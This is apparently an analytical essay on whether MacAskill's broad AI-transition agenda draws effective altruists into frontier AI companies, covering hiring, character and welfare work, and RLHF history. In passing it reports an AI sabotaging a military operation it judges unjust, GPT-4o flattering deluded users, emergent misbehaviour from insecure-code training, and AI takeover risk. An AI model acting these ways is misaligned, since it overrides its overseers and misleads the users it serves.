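# Do broad AI-transition agendas lead safety-minded people into frontier AI companies?

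## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for how to do the most good. Its established causes are global health, factory farming, pandemic prevention and artificial intelligence (AI) safety, and AI has lately overshadowed the others. Some of its members now work for the companies that build the technology they worry about. People have long debated whether they should, and since 2025 a narrower debate has grown out of that one, about whether a broader view of what it takes for AI to turn out well is leading more of them into those companies.

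Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier AI companies, meaning companies that build the most capable general AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says such companies aim to build "superintelligence", an AI system much smarter than any human. Much of their research and engineering is capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful. Other staff work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. People in product, policy, communications or operations have capabilities-adjacent roles, meaning they build no models themselves but help the company that does. A critic who fears acceleration, meaning the earlier arrival of very powerful AI, may object to all of these jobs because each helps the company advance.

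Many people reach this kind of work through an adviser or a training programme. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of EA, gives career advice. Fellowships such as MATS, or the one at the governance institute GovAI, last some months and prepare people for AI safety or governance work. Most of the programmes on cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) don't require a doctorate or earlier publications. The map lists routes into safety research alongside routes into frontier AI, and one recent addition is a paid residency at Anthropic.

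### The proposal to widen the agenda

On 10 October 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill posted *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which proposes that effective altruism (EA) make it a major aim to help the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI in the full sense, he means a model that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert, for less money, and learn from as few examples. MacAskill (2025) rejected two views he had met among colleagues, that EA had done its job by noticing AI early and could now fade away, and that it should go back to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving. He co-founded both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to *William MacAskill*, a staff page of Forethought, the research organisation where he now works.

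AI safety stays on his list of causes, next to a good many newcomers:

- the character of AI systems, that is, how they should behave and how far they should simply obey
- the welfare of AI systems, and their economic and political rights
- persuasion by AI and the damage it may do to public reasoning
- AI as an aid to better reasoning and coordination
- coups that a small group of people could carry out with AI, and the preservation of democracy
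- gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their societies bit by bit without any takeover
- the governance of space, and the risk of suffering on a vast scale

This is the broad AI-transition agenda: the view that people should work on many problems raised by advanced AI, and not mainly on misalignment.

MacAskill gave rough numbers for the change. In the courses that introduce newcomers to EA, 30% or more of the content would cover causes outside AI safety, biorisk, animal welfare and global health. About half of the movement's online debate would be about the transition to a world with AGI. About 15% of people would work mainly on causes other than the established ones, rising to 30% or more over time, and half or more would keep in mind the option of moving into such work within a few years. He added that one more person in the new areas would generally be worth more to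 the movement than one more in technical safety or governance, where many people already work. He thinks the AI problems other than technical alignment and biorisk are together at least as big as those two, and that almost nobody trains people to work on them, while MATS and similar programs train growing numbers of safety researchers.

MacAskill grants that this will look weak to someone who expects a misaligned AI to take over. The philosopher Toby Ord replied under MacAskill's post that it need not look weak even then. Suppose there is a 90% chance of takeover and, if humanity avoids that, a 90% chance that it loses most of the future's value in some other way. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Solving either problem completely raises it to 10%, while halving both risks raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, and is probably easier. The advantage of halving both shrinks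 or reverses with milder numbers. MacAskill answered with a case in which the second danger destroys only half the future's value. Solving takeover completely then preserves 50% of the value, and halving both dangers preserves 41%. Even there he prefers a mixture, since nobody expects a complete solution.

His list names problems rather than employers, and he warns that the new fields have few organisations and fellowships. He therefore expects a period in which people discuss these problems a great deal while most of them pursue other careers, intending to switch later.

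Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, had made a related case about two weeks earlier in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025). Koehler explains in a note that the memo refers to "making AI go well" because many people take "AI safety" to mean technical work against misalignment. Koehler had a much broader set of activities in mind, including work on digital minds, AI-assisted power grabs and what a good outcome would even be. Koehler wrote in a personal capacity, though the memo says 80,000 Hours had already made helping people "make AI go well" its focus.

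Koehler argues that the money, hype and politics in AI tempt people away from doing good, and that a community that thinks in openly moral terms can reward its members for doing the right thing when something else pays better. On this view, a strong EA movement protects people against the pull of the industry.

### "A talent program for Anthropic"

Holly Elmore, the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, thinks the movement does the reverse (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, for her role). Her group lobbies for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development until there is representative oversight and a safe way to continue (Future of Life Institute, *Holly Elmore*). On 27 September 2025 she wrote under Koehler's memo that "EA AI Safety is a talent program for Anthropic." She thinks "make AI go well" is code for Anthropic's own agenda. She blamed 80,000 Hours for much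 of the belief that the answer to AI risk is a high-powered job with an AI company, and said young people in EA are afraid to disagree because they would seem unsophisticated.

Ben West, replying to Elmore, partly agreed. He too was often annoyed to see EAs choose the "status/pay/comfort" of the big companies over projects he thinks more useful. But in his experience, EAs do far more than their share of the unglamorous work. He estimated that they made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at frontier companies, but more than four fifths of the people on the scrappiest safety projects he had worked on. These figures are his own impressions, and they don't fully answer the complaint, because EAs could make up most of the staff on a dozen tiny projects while a larger number of them worked at a few very large companies. Elmore replied along similar lines. She said that there is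 plenty of useful technical work elsewhere in theory, but that in practice a job at a frontier company is "the attractor", and the culture of the whole movement shifts when its ablest people take such jobs.

Williams (2026) renewed the charge on 19 November 2026 in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that EA's ties to the industry have become too close and that its members are too willing to let AI systems inherit the future.

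### Five claims

Elmore's sentence packs several assertions together. Unpacked, and with the broad agenda as the starting point, the worry is a chain:

1. A wider agenda makes more jobs at frontier AI companies count as helpful.
2. Career advisers and peers then endorse those jobs.
3. More people trained in AI safety take them as a result.
4. The companies gain talent and legitimacy.
5. The net effect is more risk from AI, or weaker criticism of the companies from outside.

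Someone could accept any of these and reject the next.

The claim that a wider agenda makes more company jobs look helpful is most plausible for work on AI character. In an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that a handful of AI companies currently decide how much discretion AI systems have and of what kind. People who want to shape that directly have few other places to work. Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has told Wiblin that whatever a person's skills are, there is probably a way to use them to help. That would apply as much to a job in company communications as to a research post at a university. But model developers have no obvious jobs for people who want to work on space governance or the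 preservation of democracy. If people choose those fields over alignment, fewer will apply to company alignment teams, so a wider agenda could in principle reduce the number who join AI companies.

Calling a problem important is different from endorsing an employer. An adviser could rank digital minds among the most pressing problems and still send everyone who cares about them to philosophy departments. Peers don't all approve of joining frontier companies either. Elmore, for example, responded to Carlsmith's move with one word, "Sellout".

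The claim about uptake is causal, and people may take jobs that advisers praise but that they would have taken anyway. The broad agenda could still send people to companies without anyone intending it. MacAskill expects most of those who care about the new fields to spend some years elsewhere first. They will want career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more effective, and a frontier company offers a lot of it. Some who join a company for this reason may stay. MacAskill does not describe this route, and the same people could just as well spend those years at a think tank or a university.

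If safety-minded people do join, how much a company gains depends on replaceability, the argument that taking a job changes little because someone similar would otherwise have filled it. If forty good engineers apply for a post, the company gains only the difference between the one it hires and the next best. But a recruit who is well known for worrying about extinction might add almost nothing to the company's output and still add a good deal to its legitimacy, because the company could not have pointed to the runner-up in the same way. The gain can also turn into a loss. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic, now public and worth about $1 trillion, as losing allies in the safety movement that helped to make it.

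The chain could end in two different harms, more risk and weaker criticism, which need different evidence. The recruits would increase risk if their safety work did not make up for the speed they add. They could weaken criticism even if they had no effect on speed. David Manheim, another commenter on Koehler's memo, thinks that friendship within a single community has made people less able to oppose the companies. *Anthropic and Dario's dream*, a post on the LessWrong forum, grants that Anthropic is honest and tries to behave ethically but still accuses it of damaging the field of AI safety, so the worry does not depend on anyone's bad faith. Yet former insiders can also be the most widely heard critics. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 over the danger of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,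 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by company chief executives who called for a slowdown.

### A shorter route to the same harm

Outside criticism might weaken even if nobody changed jobs. Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, raised this concern in a comment on MacAskill's post. He argued that some of the problems on the list, such as whether AI systems are conscious, may take decades of philosophy to solve, and that a movement that tries to solve them sooner will fill up with people whose income and standing depend on having an answer. Those people will then find it hard to agree that AI development should stop.

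MacAskill replied that he also favours slowing down, but that extra time has diminishing returns. If value grows with the logarithm of the time available, stretching the period of fastest progress from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is much easier to achieve. Dai answered that the returns depend on how many problems there are. If humanity's chance of solving one problem after pausing for x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), the chance is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and about 88% after twenty, so the second decade helps half as much as the first. If a good future requires solving four such problems, the chance of solving them all is the fourth power of that figure, or about 6% with no pause, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

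The formula is only an illustration, but it implies that a long pause is more valuable when people must solve more separate problems. This is awkward for the broad agenda, because the more problems there are, the more harm its own supporters would do if they made a pause harder to get.

### Pay, status and access

A rival explanation is that people join frontier companies because these companies pay extremely well, have prestige and let staff work with models that outsiders cannot study. If so, people with the right training would go there whatever they believed was important. West's complaint about status, pay and comfort is a version of this explanation, and MacAskill notes that technical safety researchers at some employers could start on something like $1 million a year, including equity. The sums have since grown. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and Shultz (2026), in *With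 Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the company now employs a number of new billionaires and multimillionaires who belong to EA or lean towards it.

If this explanation is right, we would still see many safety-trained people at the companies, advisers who accept their being there, and friends who hesitate to criticise friends, so these observations are weak evidence about the broad agenda. Money and ideas may also work together. The agenda can give someone who already wants a job for its salary a reason to take it, but it makes a difference only if that person would otherwise have refused.

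The two accounts make some different predictions. If the agenda matters, the flow into companies should have risen after people adopted it by more than growth in hiring and pay would explain, and the newcomers should cluster in jobs that a narrow view of AI risk gives little reason to take, such as work on AI welfare. If pay, status and access are enough to explain the flow, people who cared only about alignment should have been joining at much the same rate for years. The dates give this second account some support. Elmore wrote of something that would "continue" thirteen days before MacAskill posted his proposal, and she was describing a movement whose fellowships, by MacAskill's account, still trained people mainly for AI safety. But 80,000 Hours was already talking about making AI go well by then, so the wider idea behind MacAskill's post could still have started the flow, even though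 the post itself did not.

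## Which company jobs does a broader agenda bring in?

The argument's first claim is that a broader agenda makes more company jobs count as helpful. Whether it does depends on the job. A frontier AI company employs people to train models, secure them, sell them, study their effects and explain them to governments. Someone who wants to make AI less dangerous could judge these jobs by any of three tests.

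The *catastrophe test* asks whether the job targets catastrophic misalignment or misuse, such as an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. The *broad-list test* accepts work on any problem on MacAskill's list of causes. That list includes AI safety and biorisk, so a job that passes the catastrophe test passes this one too. The *trust test* asks only whether the job helps a company that the person trusts to handle AI better than its rivals would. For eight kinds of job, the answers are roughly these:

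| Job | Catastrophe test | Broad-list test | Trust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information security | Yes, where it protects models from theft | Yes, for the same reason | Yes |
| AI character | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Model welfare | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Economic and societal-impact research | Rarely | In part | Yes |
| Public policy | In part | In part, on more topics | Yes |
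| Consumer product | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Pretraining | No | Rarely | Yes |

Alignment research qualifies under any test. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes running experiments that help people understand and steer powerful AI systems. Security work qualifies when it stops thieves from copying a dangerous model, but security departments also do much other work. In April 2026, Anthropic's list of openings, *Join our team*, included an investigator of insider risks, but also a campus security manager and someone to handle compliance with US health privacy law.

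Replacing the catastrophe test with the broad-list test changes the answers for character, welfare, and economic and social research. It hardly changes them for consumer product work or for pretraining, the first big stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Those two kinds of work qualify only for someone who trusts the company.

The broad agenda does not include trust in a company. Someone who cares only about misalignment may still believe that a careful company should stay at the frontier, and may take a pretraining job for that reason. If safety-minded people are moving into pretraining, their opinion of the employer (or of the salary) probably explains it better than a list of causes does. However, in the 80,000 Hours interview with MacAskill, Wiblin pointed out that pretraining shapes much of a model's personality. A pretraining engineer could therefore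 describe the job as character work, although that description would not fit most of the role.

Anthropic's list of openings had several hundred posts. More than fifty had "account executive", a sales job, in the title, five mentioned pretraining, three mentioned economics or societal impacts, and none mentioned model welfare. Openings are a poor guide to how many people a company employs on something, since a team may be full. Still, very few posts would qualify under the broad-list test compared with the number that would qualify based on trust in Anthropic.

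### Welfare, economics and policy

Anthropic had someone working on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern, well before MacAskill's post of October 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* reported in 2024 that the company had hired Kyle Fish, who had co-founded Eleos AI, a research organisation for AI sentience and wellbeing, earlier that year. This is the sort of move the critics have in mind, in which a founder of a new field's first nonprofit joins a frontier company within months. But Eleos continued without him and, according to *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, now works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences and possible consciousness, so people can do some of this work without joining the company.

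Anthropic launched a full model welfare programme in 2025 and began recruiting for it. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Welfare* would test how reliable a model's reports about itself are, look inside models for features that might bear on welfare, and develop verifiable promises to models. The job also included putting changes into production, such as letting a model end a distressing conversation. Base pay was $315,000 to $340,000 a year. Anthropic wanted experience in empirical AI research or technical safety research. It welcomed knowledge of moral philosophy but warned that this would not make up for a lack of engineering skill.

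An alignment team would want much the same person as a welfare team. If the new welfare researcher would otherwise have joined Anthropic's alignment team, the broad agenda has only changed which team they work on. The company gains someone only if that person would otherwise have stayed outside it.

Welfare work has some bearing on the product, although it looks far from sales. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* describes overlaps with the company's work on alignment, safeguards and Claude's character. Anthropic also interviewed a Claude model and acted on a suggestion in the answers, to help users cope when the company retires a model they have grown attached to. Its support pages now have a section on adapting to new model personas. This helps customers a little, but it is hardly a reason to think that welfare researchers speed up AI.

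Google DeepMind has recruited for more academic roles. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* described a post studying machine consciousness and how AGI would affect the economy, law, health and education. DeepMind later hired Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher, as a "Philosopher". NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness* reports that his work, starting in May 2026, covers machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI. Shevlin (2026), in *Henry Shevlin CV*, still lists a post at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence alongside the new one. It seems very unlikely that a company concerned only with misalignment would have hired him for this job. Here the broader agenda does bring in a new profession, although an established philosopher is not the young safety trainee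 the critics mostly worry about.

Economics and social research at Anthropic became part of a larger group in March 2026, when the company put three research teams into a new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark. Two of the teams, Societal Impacts and Economic Research, study how people use AI and how it affects jobs. The third, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what the company's models can do, and its work would largely pass the catastrophe test already. The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

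Its founding hires were Matt Botvinick, Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig. Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, came from a fellowship at Yale Law School to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Korinek is an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Hitzig had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Two of the three had therefore already worked at a frontier company.

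This research doesn't clearly pass the broad-list test, because jobs and wages aren't on MacAskill's list. An economist could justify it as work on gradual disempowerment, on the theory that people whose labour nobody needs will also lose political influence. Anthropic's *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* role fits that argument well, since the job is to model growth, the distribution of income and economic governance in futures that most economists have not taken seriously. An economist who counts how many programmers use Claude has a weaker claim. The critics have a fair point here, because MacAskill offers his list only as an illustration, which makes it easy to stretch.

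These teams also serve the business more directly than the welfare programme does. In *Research Economist, Economic Research*, Anthropic expects the work to shape public policy debate and the company's own business and product decisions. On the team page *Societal Impacts*, Anthropic promises to turn findings about users into changes to Claude's behaviour and "product improvements". Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026) offers $350,000 to $850,000 a year to a researcher who will study real conversations for signs of unsafe behaviour and then help to improve the model. One of Hitzig's tasks is to connect the economics work to model training. On 22 July, Anthropic (2026) turned its economic data into a feature by letting users question Claude about the company's index of how people use AI at work.

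The research still has some value to someone who holds the broad agenda. If a study finds that Claude makes its users worse at reasoning, that person would want the company to change Claude. But a critic of acceleration is right that the same researcher also makes the product better, and that a company can't easily get one effect without the other.

OpenAI's economic research has led to a public dispute. The company lists its *Economist* job under finance, and its *Senior Economist* listing describes a team that informs both company strategy and the public conversation. Tom Cunningham, an economist on that team, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, which described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had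 grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. If the four are right, an economist who joined to warn the public would have been unable to do the most useful part of the job.

Only some public policy work clearly passes the catastrophe test. Anthropic's policy staff work on model safety and transparency, which would pass, and on export controls, which might. They also work on protecting households from higher electricity bills, on investment in infrastructure, and on "democratic leadership in AI". That last phrase probably means that democratic countries should build the most advanced AI, a goal that is convenient for an American company and different from preserving democracy, which is one of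 MacAskill's causes.

### AI character

The tests are hardest to apply to work on AI character, because the same person's work can affect the risk of catastrophe, how pleasant the product is to use and how many people pay for it. It is also the company work that MacAskill has argued for most strongly.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, define character as a stable set of dispositions that shapes how an AI system acts when it faces an ethical choice, an ambiguity or a conflict. They count the instructions and filters around a model as part of the system. They expect AI systems to advise leaders, draft laws, run organisations and perhaps fight wars. People in such positions have sometimes changed history by using their judgement. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on.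 In 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian White House, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems do these jobs, the companies that design them will in effect choose who fills most of the world's posts.

One of MacAskill and Davidson's examples shows how much can depend on a detail of an AI's character. A general planning a coup tells the AI in charge of a new regiment to build it out of AI systems that are loyal only to him and able to break the law. An AI that obeys the law, but has no rule against creating other AIs that don't, carries out the order. An AI with a slightly different character refuses and reports him. They do not conclude that AI systems should always follow their consciences. In another example, a model with admirable values sabotages a military operation that it has reason to think unjust. The president accuses its maker of building an ideological weapon,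 and a purely obedient model from a competitor replaces it.

So far this argument falls under the broad-list test, since it concerns coups, war and public reasoning in a world where AI does what its designers intended. MacAskill and Davidson add that an AI's character may lower the chance of an AI takeover. Some characters may be easier to instil, and some may keep an AI safe even when training only partly succeeds, because an AI can still be honest when it fails to defer. A misaligned AI that is risk-averse might also prefer a modest, certain reward to a gamble on seizing power.

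Wiblin put the opposite case to MacAskill. He argued that an AI with no aims of its own has no reason to seize power, and that if it began to manipulate people, its makers would immediately know something had gone wrong. If the model had a rich moral character, they might wonder whether they had trained it to act that way. MacAskill called this a great argument but was unsure whether it works. He answered that a model learns from text by people who have goals, so it may pick up a goal anyway, and perhaps a worse one. He also fears that a model trained to obey any order will take on the other traits of people who obey any order. Researchers have seen something similar, when models they trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated ways. MacAskill thinks the question should be tested by experiment. Until it is settled, character work only partly passes the catastrophe test,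 because a well-meant design could make a takeover more likely.

Another doubt is that competition may leave a designer at a company with little to decide. MacAskill and Davidson concede that customers, voters and armies will reward some AI characters and punish others, and that users can often get round a character they dislike by rewording a request or retraining the model. They reply that only a handful of companies will lead the field, and that change may come too fast for the market to remove small differences. They add that constitutional crises are so rare that no customer will choose a model for its conduct in one. Early choices may also last, because people used to an AI with scruples could be horrified by one without them, while people used to an AI that acts as a tool could resent scruples.

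These replies are convincing for rare emergencies, where good conduct costs a company almost nothing, but weak for everyday chat, where companies compete hardest. Much of the paid work is on everyday chat. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* role, on a team for personality and model behaviour, includes helping to make models that feel "uniquely tailored to each user". MacAskill and Davidson list this kind of customisation among the forces that could leave character designers with little influence.

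OpenAI has also moved its character work closer to the rest of model training. In August 2025 it moved its Model Behavior team, of roughly 14 researchers, into the larger group that improves models after pretraining, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. A later OpenAI advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience*, is for a job on the team that sets ChatGPT's default character. The first duty listed is research to "improve model capability and performance", and the job pays $295,000 to $555,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality* is for another personality job, on the team that trains the company's most advanced agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. By OpenAI's own description, someone who took either job out of concern about coups would also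 be doing capabilities work.

Anthropic treats similar work as alignment. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* describes a job training models to be more honest, reason better about morality and have good character, and helping to put the results into the models that customers use. Joe Carlsmith's job, working on the document that sets out Claude's character, is similar. The difference in labels is some evidence of how each company thinks, but weaker evidence of the work's effect, because better behaviour also makes Claude easier to sell.

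Work on sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, can serve both safety and a company's business. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it praise the insight of users who had plainly lost touch with reality, such as a person who believed that the FBI was speaking to them through the television. Flattery on that scale could distort decisions throughout a society, and a flattering adviser is dangerous for the head of an AI company who wants to hear that a risky model is ready for release. Yet many users were upset when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and MacAskill concluded from their complaints that most of them missed its friendship more than its flattery. A designer who removes the flattery and keeps the warmth protects vulnerable people, slightly improves the advice that powerful people get, and gives customers a reason to stay. A supporter would welcome all of these results,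 while an opponent of acceleration would point out that the customers' subscriptions pay for the next model.

MacAskill and Wiblin agreed that, even at the leading companies, a few people are mainly responsible for a model's personality. MacAskill added that Anthropic and OpenAI had character teams and that Google DeepMind, when he last heard, did not. The episode's summary, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80000_Hours, 2026), describes the field as understaffed at most companies. That makes an extra recruit more valuable if they have a say in what the model should be like. The case is weaker for an engineer who joins a larger team to carry out other people's choices, and whose work also improves the company's product.

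The argument for working on AI character also doesn't always lead to a company. MacAskill and Davidson want people to work out what characters AI systems should have and to get companies to build them. Both do the first kind of work from a nonprofit. They also suggest agreeing in advance with governments and other powerful parties on what advanced AI systems will and won't do, perhaps in a form that outsiders can verify. A company employee would be an odd choice to lead those talks.

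### Causes with few company jobs

The companies offer few jobs on much of the rest of MacAskill's list. No job title among Anthropic's openings mentioned space, democracy or coups. People study these subjects at places like Forethought, which in the autumn of 2026 published an essay on whether the first country or company into space could lock everyone else out, and a podcast about AI and America's dominance in rocket launches.

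Some of this work aims to restrain the frontier companies. *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* describes the writer's colleague Stefan Torges, whose job includes pressing AI companies to adopt safeguards that Forethought's researchers recommend. The conflict with the companies is even sharper in research on AI-enabled coups, because the people who run a company may be the ones best placed to misuse its most powerful model. It would be strange to rely mainly on their own employees to guard against that.

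There are, however, indirect routes into the companies. Someone has to train an AI to refuse to help with a coup, and MacAskill and Davidson put concentration of power first among the problems that AI character affects. A person who starts out worried about coups could therefore join a character team for that same reason. Work on the rule of law, such as Botvinick's at Anthropic, is another route.

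The argument that widening the agenda draws people away from companies rests mostly on pay. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* cites million-dollar packages in technical safety as part of a case for sending people elsewhere, since the movement has less need to encourage work that is already so well rewarded. The essay contrasts this work with public campaigning, which pays much less and brings "a lot more hate". On this reasoning, the narrow agenda sends people into the companies, because the best-paid alignment jobs are there.

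The argument is strong only for causes that have no company team. Anthropic advertised the same base salary, $315,000 to $340,000, for model welfare as for alignment finetuning, and $300,000 to $405,000 for its economist of transformative AI. A researcher who leaves alignment for digital minds need not take a pay cut if the new job is at Anthropic. The agenda can draw people away from companies only as fast as others create jobs outside them, and MacAskill himself compares the new fields to work on AI takeover around 2014.

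People have moved in both directions between nonprofits and AI companies. Fish went from a nonprofit to Anthropic. Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he now works on evaluation methods there. Korinek is only on leave from his university.

### Measuring the two effects

When a broad agenda moves people from alignment to other causes, frontier companies gain people only if those who move are more likely to join a company than they would have been in alignment. Suppose that 200 people finish safety fellowships in a year and that half of them would normally join frontier companies. A broad agenda then persuades 40 of the 200 to work on something other than alignment. About 20 of those 40 would otherwise have joined a company. If most of the 40 choose space or democracy and find work outside, so that only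 10 join, the companies lose 10 people. If most choose character or welfare and 30 join, the companies gain 10.

Two further groups could change that result. Some of the 160 who stay with alignment may start to accept product or policy jobs because their friends now talk about helping AI go well in general. If this brings in 15 people who would otherwise have stayed outside the companies, they outweigh the loss of 10 in the first case. The companies may also hire philosophers, lawyers and economists who would never have applied for a safety fellowship and so would be missing from any count of fellows.

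The most direct evidence would come from asking people on the character, welfare and economics teams what other offers they had. If most of them turned down an alignment job at a frontier company, the agenda has mainly changed which jobs people take at these companies. If most turned down jobs at universities and nonprofits, it has brought new people into the companies. Fellowships could also record which problem each applicant cares about and where they work two years later. The comparison should be between people with similar technical skills, because good engineers get company offers whichever problem they care about.

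Comparing the years before and after MacAskill's post would be misleading, because Anthropic's welfare programme and OpenAI's behaviour team already existed when he wrote it. Hiring by a new employer would be a better test. If a well-funded institute for digital minds offered twenty jobs at a decent salary and filled them largely from Anthropic's applicant pool, that would be good evidence that the broad agenda can draw people away from companies. If the institute struggled to fill its posts while Anthropic's welfare team had hundreds of applicants, that would support the critics.

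## Did a narrow focus on alignment keep researchers out of capabilities work?

The years before the broad agenda caught on offer a rough comparison. At that time, people who feared an AI catastrophe worried mainly about misalignment, and few would have considered AI welfare or space governance part of their job. If that narrower focus kept them out of capabilities work, critics have good reason to blame the broad agenda for safety-minded people later joining frontier AI companies, but if it didn't, something other than breadth must be leading them there.

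Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that a narrow focus on alignment didn't keep researchers out of capabilities work. Ngo worked at DeepMind, partly on its safety team, from 2018 to 2020, and joined OpenAI in 2021. By his account, alignment researchers did much to advance the frontier at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world, but he argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want should not be trusted with great power. His account draws partly on published papers and two recent books, but a good deal of it comes from his own memory or from what colleagues told him.

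### InstructGPT and human feedback

Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, expected AGI to come from scaled-up versions of ordinary machine learning. Researchers could therefore start work on alignment at once with existing systems. He hoped that people would eventually supervise powerful AI systems with the help of other AI systems. The first practical step towards this was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

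Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and took three steps:

1. The model learned to imitate good answers that labelers had written. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. On about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give every answer a score. The gap between two scores stands for the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other, so a lead of one point means a chance of 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%.
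3. The first model practised on about 31,000 prompts and adjusted itself to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model of step 1. The penalty makes it harder for the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The safety reason for training InstructGPT was that predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. InstructGPT behaved better than GPT-3 in some ways. On tasks where it should have used only a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

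InstructGPT was also far more useful. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. This choice supports Ngo's view that alignment and capabilities research had merged.

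Ngo relies on the 1.3-billion result but misdescribes it. The larger model in that comparison was plain GPT-3, not, as he writes, a model that had already gone through supervised training (step 1). Ouyang and colleagues used the supervised model only as the baseline for measuring all the others. The error matters because Christiano thinks step 1 alone would have done nearly as well, and a comparison with plain GPT-3 can't test that claim. Ngo has better support in another result from the same paper, where InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline in about 73% of comparisons, so the later steps did add a good deal.

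Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, suggested to Ngo that the 1.3-billion-parameter model's result is inflated because the model was trained to please the people who then judged it. Ngo grants that this could greatly reduce the hundredfold size advantage. But Ouyang and colleagues had tested for this with new labelers who had produced none of the training data, and those labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. Both groups came from the same suppliers, so the test is weaker evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

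### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

The safety reason for OpenAI's next example was honesty. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to search the web through a text browser, collect quotations and write an answer with references, which made it easier for labelers to check the facts. On a test built around common misconceptions, the best model's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

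Ngo remembers John Schulman, who helped lead WebGPT, presenting it as alignment work on the grounds that models that can look things up would be more honest. The paper supports Ngo's account. Nakano and colleagues discuss at length how to reduce false statements, and they thank Christiano and Barnes for suggesting the project and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for suggesting work on factual errors. But a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, commenting on Ngo's post, recalls telling the people involved that theirs was obviously not a good theory of how to help.

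The model gained the ability to research and answer open-ended questions. Labelers preferred its answers 56% of the time over those of people using the same browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit.

Ngo's evidence for the next link, from WebGPT to ChatGPT, is weaker. As he understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and he quotes an unnamed member of the team who described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". The claim is plausible, and Ngo was working at OpenAI at the time, but it rests on hearsay.

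### Bigger models for the sake of safety

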